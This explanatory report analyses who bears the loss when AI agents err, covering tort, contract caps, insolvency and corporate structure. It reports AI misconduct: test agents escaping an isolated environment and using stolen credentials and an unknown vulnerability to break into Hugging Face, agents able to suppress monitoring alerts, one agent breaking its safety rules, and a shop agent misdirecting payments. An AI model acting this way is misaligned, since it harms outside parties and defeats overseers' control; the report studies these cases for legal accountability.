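Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That is not true of every incident. As Brinsa points out, PocketOS's agent broke its written safety rules, although it never exceeded its access. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed. A company that gives software the power to do damage can reasonably be held responsible even when the software does what the company had forbidden.

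Ferguson thinks a provider whose product has lawful uses is responsible for what a customer does with it only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the customer plans something illegal. He argued this in 2024, when he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr.

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC chair would rather use existing law than ask for new powers. In April 2026, the chair told lawmakers that the FTC shouldn't be an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). His remarks don't bind courts. They also don't give people outside the contract a claim of their own, because private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

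### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well experimental models could hack. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment onto the internet and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach its servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the agents.

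Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, though the two statements may refer to different companies' customers.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have a good argument that OpenAI was careless, because a company that tells its models to hack can foresee that they might hack the wrong target. Recovering its losses would be harder, because a court might treat the money it presumably spent on investigating the attack and securing its systems as purely economic loss. The owners of the five datasets would face the same difficulty if the agents only read or copied their data.

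The EU directive would not help Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI was still testing the experimental models. The employee analogy would help Hugging Face more, since the agents were trying to complete their task, but a court would first have to accept it. Hugging Face may also have a claim in contract, because OpenAI publishes some of its models on the platform and has presumably accepted its terms.

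The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims recover the cost of responding to an attack, so pure economic loss is less of an obstacle. But it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that this requirement makes hacking laws poorly suited to autonomous agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. OpenAI intended its agents to hack during a test but, as far as anyone has shown, did not intend them to hack Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This seems right for criminal hacking law but too broad for negligence.

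### California's suit against OpenAI

On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, and it plans to seek testimony from executives, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

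California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while testing dangerous models, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

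Bonta argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. As evidence that the danger continues, he cites OpenAI's later report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

Neither theory is a claim for Hugging Face's losses. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly. Hugging Face would probably get nothing back, because its losses from the attack were not payments to OpenAI.

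He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But a judge might instead count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the company had made so many deceptive communications. Court orders that slowed OpenAI's research could cost it more than the penalties.

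OpenAI has replied mainly through its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it also suggests that the danger was well known, and a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. AB 316 would make it hard for OpenAI to argue in its defense that the agents had acted autonomously.

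Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no judge was known to have ruled on any part of the case.

Florida used a wider range of legal theories when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it is asking for damages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit concerns a chatbot, but a ruling on strict liability could matter for agents too.

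### The debate over strict liability

The main argument for making companies strictly liable for their agents' mistakes is that care can't remove all the risk. Even with the $4,000 safety device installed, the retailer's tenants face $2,500 of expected flood damage a year. The tenants bear that cost under negligence, while the retailer bears it under strict liability.

The retailer would buy the device under either rule, so strict liability would not necessarily make it more careful. Strict liability would cost the retailer $10,000 a year without the device and $6,500 with it. But the rule could change whether the retailer uses the agent at all, an effect the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1980. Suppose the agent saves $5,000 a year in wages and energy. Under negligence, the retailer would gain $1,000 after paying for the device, while the tenants would lose $2,500. Under strict liability,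 the retailer would lose $1,500 by using the agent, so it would keep its caretaker. If the agent saved $20,000 a year, the retailer would use it under either rule, and the choice of rule would change only who pays for the floods.

This example ignores the caretaker's mistakes. If the caretaker would cause just as many floods, discouraging the use of the agent does not protect the tenants. But the retailer already has to pay when its caretaker is careless, so strict liability for agents would remove a legal advantage they now have over employees.

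Another argument for strict liability is that it makes cases easier to prove. The tenants would only have to show that the agent caused the flood, not which of several companies had made which mistake. In his complaint, the California Attorney General also objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Opponents reply that strict liability would discourage useful agents. An agent that notices fires sooner than a caretaker also benefits the tenants, who pay the retailer nothing for it. If the retailer must pay for every flood but gains nothing from the fires its agent prevents, it may stop using an agent that makes the building safer overall.

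Small deployers have a further reason to object, because they are less able to absorb a large loss. A $500,000 flood would take half of the hypothetical retailer's cash and ruin many corner shops. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage the risk, including by insuring it. If only large companies could afford the liability, the rule might also protect them from smaller competitors.

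Making the provider pay instead would spare the corner shop and let the provider spread the cost over all its customers. But a provider may not know that a customer has connected the model to sprinklers above someone's home. PocketOS's loss depended partly on a token that PocketOS had created and partly on Railway's deletion rules, neither of which the model's developer controlled. If providers had to pay for every such mistake, they would have good reason to restrict what customers can connect, and deployers would have less reason to be careful.

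Stanciuc reports that the Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. US politicians disagree about what form liability should take. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. In 2020 the European Parliament suggested strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury, but the Commission did not take up the idea.

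Strict liability would help the café only if the legislature extended it to pure economic loss, and then one agent's mistake could lead to thousands of claims. The Parliament's proposal covered some economic losses but capped them, together with property damage, at €1 million. Even without a cap, liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay.

The objections to strict liability are weaker for tests like OpenAI's than for the retailer's sprinklers. A laboratory that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack chooses the risk, knows more about the model than anyone else and controls the environment the model must not leave. Making the laboratory pay for any escape would give it a reason to run fewer of these tests, or to run them offline. But laboratories might also run fewer tests that reveal dangerous abilities before release, so legislators might want to combine strict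 liability with a requirement to test.

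## How contracts move the loss between provider and deployer

The retailer accepted its provider's terms before the agent paid its first refund, and those terms largely determine how the two companies share a loss. Suppose the retailer pays the provider 25 cents for each of its 40,000 monthly refunds, or $120,000 a year. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If this provider has done so, it owes at most $120,000 of the $3.96 million the retailer lost in one night.

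### What the retailer has to get past

Before the cap matters, the retailer has to show that the provider broke a promise, and many software providers promise very little in their contracts. A customer who buys software "as is" accepts it with its faults. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. A retailer with a contract like that could sue for negligence instead, but courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, and Anthropic's cap also applies to negligence claims.

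The provider may also have excluded consequential loss, meaning loss that follows from the customer's particular circumstances and not directly from the breach. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The mill's owners could not recover the profits they lost while it stood idle, because the carrier had no reason to expect the stoppage.

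The retailer has a good argument that its $3.96 million is a direct loss, since a faulty refund agent can be expected to issue wrong refunds. A company whose agent deletes a database is in a weaker position, because Anthropic lists lost data, profits, revenue and contracts among the losses it excludes. But the wording can also be read to exclude lost data only when the loss is consequential, and the company could argue that its loss was a direct result of the delete command.

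Caps are defensible because a provider that earns 25 cents on a refund can hardly afford to guarantee it against a $5,940 mistake, and the retailer is better placed to set a daily spending limit on its own account. But only the provider can test an update before it reaches every customer, and a cap weakens its financial reason to test carefully. If one faulty update cost 100 similar retailers a total of $396 million, the provider would owe them at most $12 million, or about 3 percent. Its reputation would also suffer, which gives it another reason to test.

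### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms on agents

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a section on autonomous agents, which OpenAI calls "dots", and related features. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including its transactions. They must also supervise it to a degree that suits the task. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such contracts, dates the clause on agents to 30 September 2026 in its *OpenAI Business Terms*.

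| Contract | Most the provider will pay | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Payments in the past 12 months | User responsible |
| OpenAI, consumer | Payments in the past 12 months or $100, whichever is more | User responsible |
| Anthropic, business | Fees in the past 12 months | No specific clause, but customer responsible for all activity under its account |
| Anthropic, consumer | Payments in the past six months or $100, whichever is more | User responsible |

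The figures for OpenAI come from ConductAtlas. These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones.

OpenAI's clause probably has little effect on liability between the user and a shop, because courts already attribute the acts of AI agents to their owners, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes. The clause matters more when the user wants OpenAI to pay for the mistake. OpenAI also requires users to report payment errors promptly to their bank or payment company, but this may not help much if the bank treats the agent's payment as authorised.

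Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Anthropic supplies these "as is", warns that they may not work as the user intended, and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. That is sensible advice for an answer, which a person can check before using it, but an action may already have lost the user money by the time they check it. A subscriber who paid $20 a month would recover at most $120, equal to six months of fees.

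Anthropic's business terms were evidently written for text. They require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them before use. A tool call is also an output, because the model generates it in response to an input. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds without review has therefore arguably decided that no review was needed, and Anthropic could argue that the retailer is responsible for the consequences. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override the main contract where the two conflict, so a business has to read both.

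### Better protection for copyright

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually the cost of a claim by a third party. Both companies offer business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims. If the retailer's system writes a product description and a rival sues because it copies theirs, Anthropic will defend the retailer and pay any judgment, without applying its cap. The retailer gets no indemnity if the same system deletes the whole product catalogue.

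Providers have decent reasons to treat copyright claims differently from agents' mistakes when they indemnify customers. Copyright claims often concern training data that the provider chose and the customer cannot inspect, and the provider has its own interest in winning them. The loss from an agent's mistake depends much more on what the customer has connected the agent to. However, these reasons support a limited indemnity for agents rather than none, because a model's confusing cents with dollars is as much the provider's doing as its reproducing someone's article.

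The copyright indemnities also have large gaps. OpenAI does not indemnify a customer who should have known that the output was infringing, ignored OpenAI's safety features, or combined the output with another company's products. It also excludes all beta services and trademark claims over commercial use. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations. Agents do most of their work through other companies' software, so this exclusion could leave many of them uncovered, depending on how broadly a court reads "combination".

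Business customers must in turn indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses of its services. Almost everything an agent does follows from some input, so the clause could reach quite far, and the cap does not apply to it. Suppose the retailer had bought its sprinkler agent from Anthropic and the flooded tenants sued Anthropic for $500,000. Anthropic could argue that the claim related to the retailer's instructions and ask the retailer to pay all of it. The retailer would reply that the claim related to the model's error. The consumer terms expressly require users to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use of Actions.

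### When courts refuse to enforce the clauses

A contract binds only the people who made it, so a liability cap agreed between the provider and the deployer doesn't limit what the tenants can recover from the provider. Courts mostly enforce these caps between the provider and the deployer, with exceptions that vary by country.

California law governs Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe. A state statute voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a sauce company alleged that its manufacturer had set out to copy its barbecue sauce and sell it directly to a grocery chain. Their contract barred recovery of lost profits. The California Supreme Court held that the statute also bars contracts from limiting damages for wilful injury, but companies can still limit damages for an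 ordinary breach of contract. A provider rarely intends its agent to overpay, so the ruling would not help the retailer much.

The retailer has a better argument if it claims gross negligence, which is a far more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. California courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that release a party from liability for gross negligence. The retailer might succeed if the provider had seen the confusion between cents and dollars in its own tests and released the update anyway. To prove that, the retailer would need the provider's internal records.

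English courts can go further, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets them strike out unreasonable limits on liability in a supplier's standard terms, even between businesses. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a district's population, so the council set its local tax too low and claimed about £1.3 million. ICL had capped its liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL could not justify the figure and had £50 million of insurance, although the appeal judges reduced the damages. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the appeal judges upheld a clause that capped a computer retailer's claim of about £5.5 million at roughly the £105,000 it had paid. They thought that two experienced companies could best judge what was reasonable.

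Like the council, the hypothetical retailer probably accepted standard terms without negotiating. But a British retailer that bought directly from Anthropic might not be able to use the 1977 act, because Anthropic's terms for business customers in Britain and the European Economic Area apply Irish law and require arbitration in Dublin. Customers elsewhere must arbitrate in San Francisco, and all customers give up class actions as far as the law allows. If 100 retailers suffered the same fault under such terms, each would have to bring its own case for at most $120,000, and legal fees could take much of that.

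Consumers have stronger rights. EU law lets courts disregard unfair standard terms in consumer contracts. It also prevents traders from using a contract to remove consumers' remedies for faulty digital services. These remedies are mainly repair, a lower price or cancellation, while national law governs damages. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions do not allow its disclaimers, and ConductAtlas says mandatory law in Europe may also limit the liability cap in Anthropic's business terms. US consumers usually have to show that a term is unconscionable, which is harder.

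### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has said that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims from customers and users over agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company also said it was uncertain when, or even whether, an agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of such claims in a prospectus that was not yet public.

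The provider could lose money if a court held that an agent's order did not bind the deployer. If the agent had ordered 50 sofas, for example, the seller would have an unpaid bill and no contract with anyone, so it might sue the provider. The provider could not rely on the liability cap in its contract with the deployer, because the seller never agreed to that cap.

Anthropic's public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company expects it may face claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn. These could arise from a model's outputs, autonomous agents or the way customers use the technology. Anthropic may therefore face a claim even when a customer contributed to the mistake. If the customer configured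 the agent badly or supervised it carelessly, Anthropic could use that to reduce or defeat an outsider's claim, but it would still have to defend itself.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. Companies list remote dangers partly because shareholders may sue over the ones they leave out, so investors shouldn't read too much into any one warning. The warnings are good evidence that the law is unsettled, but they reveal little about how much Anthropic expects to pay. They might also come up in court, where a provider that has told investors its agents may delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse can't easily call such a mistake unforeseeable.

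### Dividing up the $3.96 million

After the agent's worst night, the retailer can try to recover its loss from its customers, the provider and an insurer. Suppose it recovers half the money from customers, who generally have no right to keep a mistaken overpayment. Suppose also that the provider pays the full amount of its liability cap, and that the retailer's insurance has a sub-limit (a lower maximum for one kind of loss) of $500,000 for errors made by software.

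| | Amount | Loss still with the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid refunds | $3.96 million | $3.96 million |
| Repaid by customers | $1.98 million | $1.98 million |
| Paid by the provider | $120,000 | $1.86 million |
| Paid by the insurer | $500,000 | $1.36 million |

The retailer bears about a third of the loss and the provider about 3 percent. The provider's payment is roughly what the retailer would recover if 20 of the 667 customers repaid in full, so the retailer should probably seek repayment from customers before it pursues a claim against the provider.

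Each of these recoveries is uncertain, and some matter much more than others.

| Change in assumption | Loss left with the retailer |
|---|---|
| Provider agrees to a cap of five years' fees | $880,000 |
| Provider pays nothing because it sold the agent "as is" | $1.48 million |
| Insurer pays nothing because the policy excludes AI errors | $1.86 million |
| Customers repay a quarter of the money instead of half | $2.35 million |
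| Customers repay nothing | $3.34 million |

Only the last of these would exceed the retailer's $3 million in net assets. A higher cap would help the retailer, but the provider would presumably charge for it, and a smaller provider might not have the money to pay claims up to the cap. If the provider built its product on another company's model, its own claim against that company is probably capped too.

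The table also doesn't show that the refunds go out in 12 hours, while the recoveries could take months or years. If the retailer's bank covered the payments, the retailer would start with no cash and owe the bank $2.96 million. Even after recovering the full $2.6 million from the original example, it would still owe $360,000, although its assets would exceed its debts by $1.64 million.

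## When the loss exceeds what the responsible firm owns

The morning after its agent overpays by $3.96 million, the hypothetical retailer is cash-flow insolvent. Assuming its bank covered the whole overpayment, the retailer has no cash left and can't pay staff and suppliers on time unless someone lends it more. It may also be balance-sheet insolvent, depending on how much of the money it recovers.

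| | Cash | Owed to the bank for the refunds | Assets minus debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | $1 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| The next morning | None | $2.96 million | −$960,000 |
| After customers repay half | None | $980,000 | $1.02 million |
| After the provider and the insurer pay | None | $360,000 | $1.64 million |

The last column leaves out money that others still owe the retailer. An unpaid claim is an asset, so a valuer who expected the retailer to recover $2.6 million would call it balance-sheet solvent from the first morning. A cautious valuer might disagree, since none of these recoveries is certain. The retailer is solvent on this measure only if those claims are worth at least $960,000.

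The final loss of $1.36 million is more than the retailer's cash but less than half of its net assets. The retailer could therefore fail over a loss it can afford, because the money comes back too late. US creditors can ask a court to put a company into bankruptcy if it generally isn't paying its debts on time, even if it owns more than it owes. The retailer could also file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy itself, which stops creditors from collecting while the company keeps operating and works out a repayment plan. But lawyers' fees would use up part of the $1.64 million.

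### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, nearly failed in this way on 1 August 2012. Its trading software was not an AI agent, because it followed fixed rules written by programmers, but the incident is the best-documented case of an automated error almost destroying a company. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

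Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

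When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept trading after it had filled the orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

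Knight's employees had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but no one acted on them. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this turned on Power Peg there as well. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop the trading. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million because it left test data in a live system, and had responded mainly by fixing that system.

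At the end of June 2012, Knight had about $365 million in cash and roughly $1.5 billion in net assets. The loss was larger than its cash but less than a third of its net assets, much like the retailer's $1.36 million. Brokers must also hold a minimum amount of capital in assets they can sell quickly, and the SEC found that the error had caused Knight "significant net capital problems". Several large customers started sending their orders elsewhere. Within a week, a group of financial firms invested $400 million for the right to about 70 percent of the company. The loss came close to bankrupting Knight, according to Finance Magnates (2013), a trade publication. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of the loss.

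Knight accounted for around 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, so other financial firms had good reason to rescue it. A retailer with $3 million in net assets is unlikely to find investors over a weekend.

### Losing money slowly

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of a company becoming insolvent because of an AI agent's mistake. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies let agents move money, and most of those that do started recently. Small companies also often close without explaining why, and one that failed after months of bad decisions by an agent would look much like any other failed business.

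In an experiment, an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom "went bankrupt", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), though this was not a legal insolvency. Journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

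The machine belonged to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which tests whether an AI agent can run a small shop. The first shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, mostly through small mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claudius gave discounts to people who pestered it and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

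By December 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also given Claudius an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80 percent. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

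Models have improved a lot since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Andon Labs, which also helped run Project Vend, has since put an AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. That shop was losing money in September 2026, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Results from a simulation may not carry over to real customers, but the shop's losses are also weak evidence against the AI, because many new shops run by people lose money.

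Small mistakes can ruin a company if there are enough of them. If the retailer otherwise broke even, the $24,000 a month its agent pays in mistaken refunds would use up its cash in about three and a half years and its net assets in more than ten. Suppose the retailer also sells $10 million of goods a month and lets an agent like Claudius set the prices. Unnecessary discounts averaging 3 percent would cost $300,000 a month, which would use up the cash in a little over three months and the net assets in ten months. No single discount would look alarming, but managers would have several months of accounts in which to notice the losses.

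### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders. A precaution costing $60,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. This would reduce the expected harm by 0.008 × $10 million, or $80,000 a year, so the precaution is worth more than it costs. But a company with only $3 million can't lose more than that. The precaution would reduce its expected loss by only 0.008 × $3 million, or $24,000 a year, so the company is $36,000 a year better off without the precaution.

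| What the company can lose | What the precaution saves it each year | Does it pay $60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400 | No |
| $3 million | $24,000 | No |
| $7.5 million | $60,000 | Indifferent |
| $10 million or more | $80,000 | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution saves it the full 1 percent of its assets. The break-even point falls from $7.5 million to $6 million. A company with $7 million in assets would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. This modestly favors negligence, but only if a court can later tell whether the company took the precaution.

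Companies with few assets may also use agents that do more harm than good. Suppose the agent saves the company $50,000 a year. Even with the precaution, it costs society $80,000 a year ($60,000 for the precaution and $20,000 in expected harm), so it would be better not to use it. But a company with $3 million in assets would skip the precaution, expect to pay $30,000 a year in damages and come out $20,000 ahead.

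The problem is probably worse for agents than for chatbots, because replacing a chatbot with an agent increases the rare, very large loss more than the average loss. If the worst plausible loss is $100,000, a company with $3 million has to take all of it into account.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to be careful. Managers don't want to lose their jobs, and an agent's mistakes often cost the deployer money before they cost anyone else, so the retailer already has a strong reason to prevent the first $3 million of mistaken refunds. Still, evidence from other industries suggests that limits on liability affect behaviour. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in a 2021 study that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 percent.

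### Limited liability

The company with $3 million may have owners with far more. Under limited liability, shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, even if the company owes much more. Without this rule, few people would risk buying shares in a business they don't control. But owners can use it to protect most of their property from claims by people their business injures.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) arose after a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable, but it let the pedestrian amend his claim. A business could similarly divide its AI agents among companies.

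Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay what it owes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists the usual grounds: the company has too little capital, the owners mix its money with their own, or the company serves to hide a fraud. US courts rarely pierce the veil over a lack of capital alone. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 decisions, Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 31 percent of tort cases and 42 percent of contract cases. The lower rate in tort cases is a little surprising, because a tort victim such as a pedestrian cannot check the company's finances beforehand, as someone signing a contract can.

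Limited liability also doesn't protect owners from claims over their own carelessness. If the retailer's owner personally connected the agent to the sprinklers and ignored warnings about it, the flooded tenants could sue her as well as the company.

### Who gets paid first

When a company goes bankrupt, outsiders injured by its agent usually rank low among its creditors. Suppose the retailer owns $5 million in property and owes $2 million, leaving the same $3 million in net assets. Its agent then causes $10 million of harm to outsiders, and the retailer closes. If the property sells for the full $5 million, US bankruptcy law would divide the money roughly as follows.

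| Creditor | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, with the retailer's property as security | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Lawyers and others handling the bankruptcy | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Staff wages and taxes with priority | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Suppliers | $600,000 | $187,000 |
| Injured outsiders | $10 million | $3.11 million |

The outsiders and the suppliers each get about 31 cents on the dollar. Shareholders get nothing.

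The bank and the suppliers chose to deal with the retailer and could have checked its accounts, charged more for the risk or asked for security. The outsiders had no such choice, yet they rank behind the bank.

The owners can reduce what outsiders recover before anything goes wrong. If they had borrowed another $2.8 million against the retailer's property and paid it to themselves as a dividend, the bank would take $4 million and the outsiders would receive about $470,000, or less than 5 cents on the dollar. A court can reverse a dividend that left the company with unreasonably little capital, but usually only for a few years afterwards.

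In 1991 Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay the tort damages that a company's assets can't cover, each in proportion to their stake. California had a similar rule for company debts of all kinds until 1931. The proposal would help outsiders harmed by an agent's mistakes, but it would also make people more cautious about investing in any business that uses agents, including safe ones.

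A provider's insolvency can hurt deployers too. If one faulty update hits 100 retailers and each has a claim capped at $120,000, the provider owes $12 million. If it has only $5 million and no other creditors, each retailer gets $50,000.

### Companies set up for agents

Many places, including Delaware, let people set up a company with almost no money. A company with $50,000 in assets could own an agent that needs only a computer and a payment account. For that company, the $60,000 precaution in Shavell's example is worth $400 a year.

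The company may have no human in control. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to put software in charge of a limited liability company under US law. Someone sets up the company, signs an agreement that it will do whatever the software decides, and then withdraws, so that the company has no human members. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that such companies would do best at crime and other antisocial activities, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that any government could stop them, because a company can move to a more permissive state or country.

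The method may not work everywhere, because many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days, and courts have not settled whether an agreement can get around that. But a careless owner can escape liability without it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and lets them work without human oversight. The founder may be hard to hold vicariously liable for what the agents do, and if the company has little money, suing it won't recover much either.

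### Agents with assets of their own

Some scholars suggest that AI agents should own assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss this as one of two possible ways to make agents accountable. The other is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. They point out that the law seldom holds people liable for things they couldn't foresee or control, and that users may struggle to control an agent given instructions as vague as "go make $1 million". An agent with legal personhood could instead be sued in its own name and pay damages from its own account.

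Arbel and colleagues make a more detailed proposal for "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. A public registry would name the owners, and each action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company. This would help an injured outsider find someone to sue, which can be difficult when several agents from different providers have worked on the same task.

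Letting agents own assets would not necessarily help outsiders get paid, and it could leave them worse off unless the owners remained liable or the law required enough insurance or collateral. Suppose the retailer puts its agent in an A-corp with $200,000, and the agent causes $10 million of harm. The outsiders can collect 2 percent of their loss from the A-corp. If the agent had belonged to the retailer, they could also have claimed against the retailer's other $2.8 million.

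Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability as the default. They argue that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making an owner pay for harm they couldn't practically have prevented would not deter anyone. The second argument seems incomplete. The owner chose to use the agent, and Shavell's example suggests that people overuse risky things when someone else bears the loss. Damages are also meant to compensate victims, even when they deter no one. Arbel and colleagues do say that courts could pierce the corporate veil more readily, and that legislators could remove limited liability if it worked badly.

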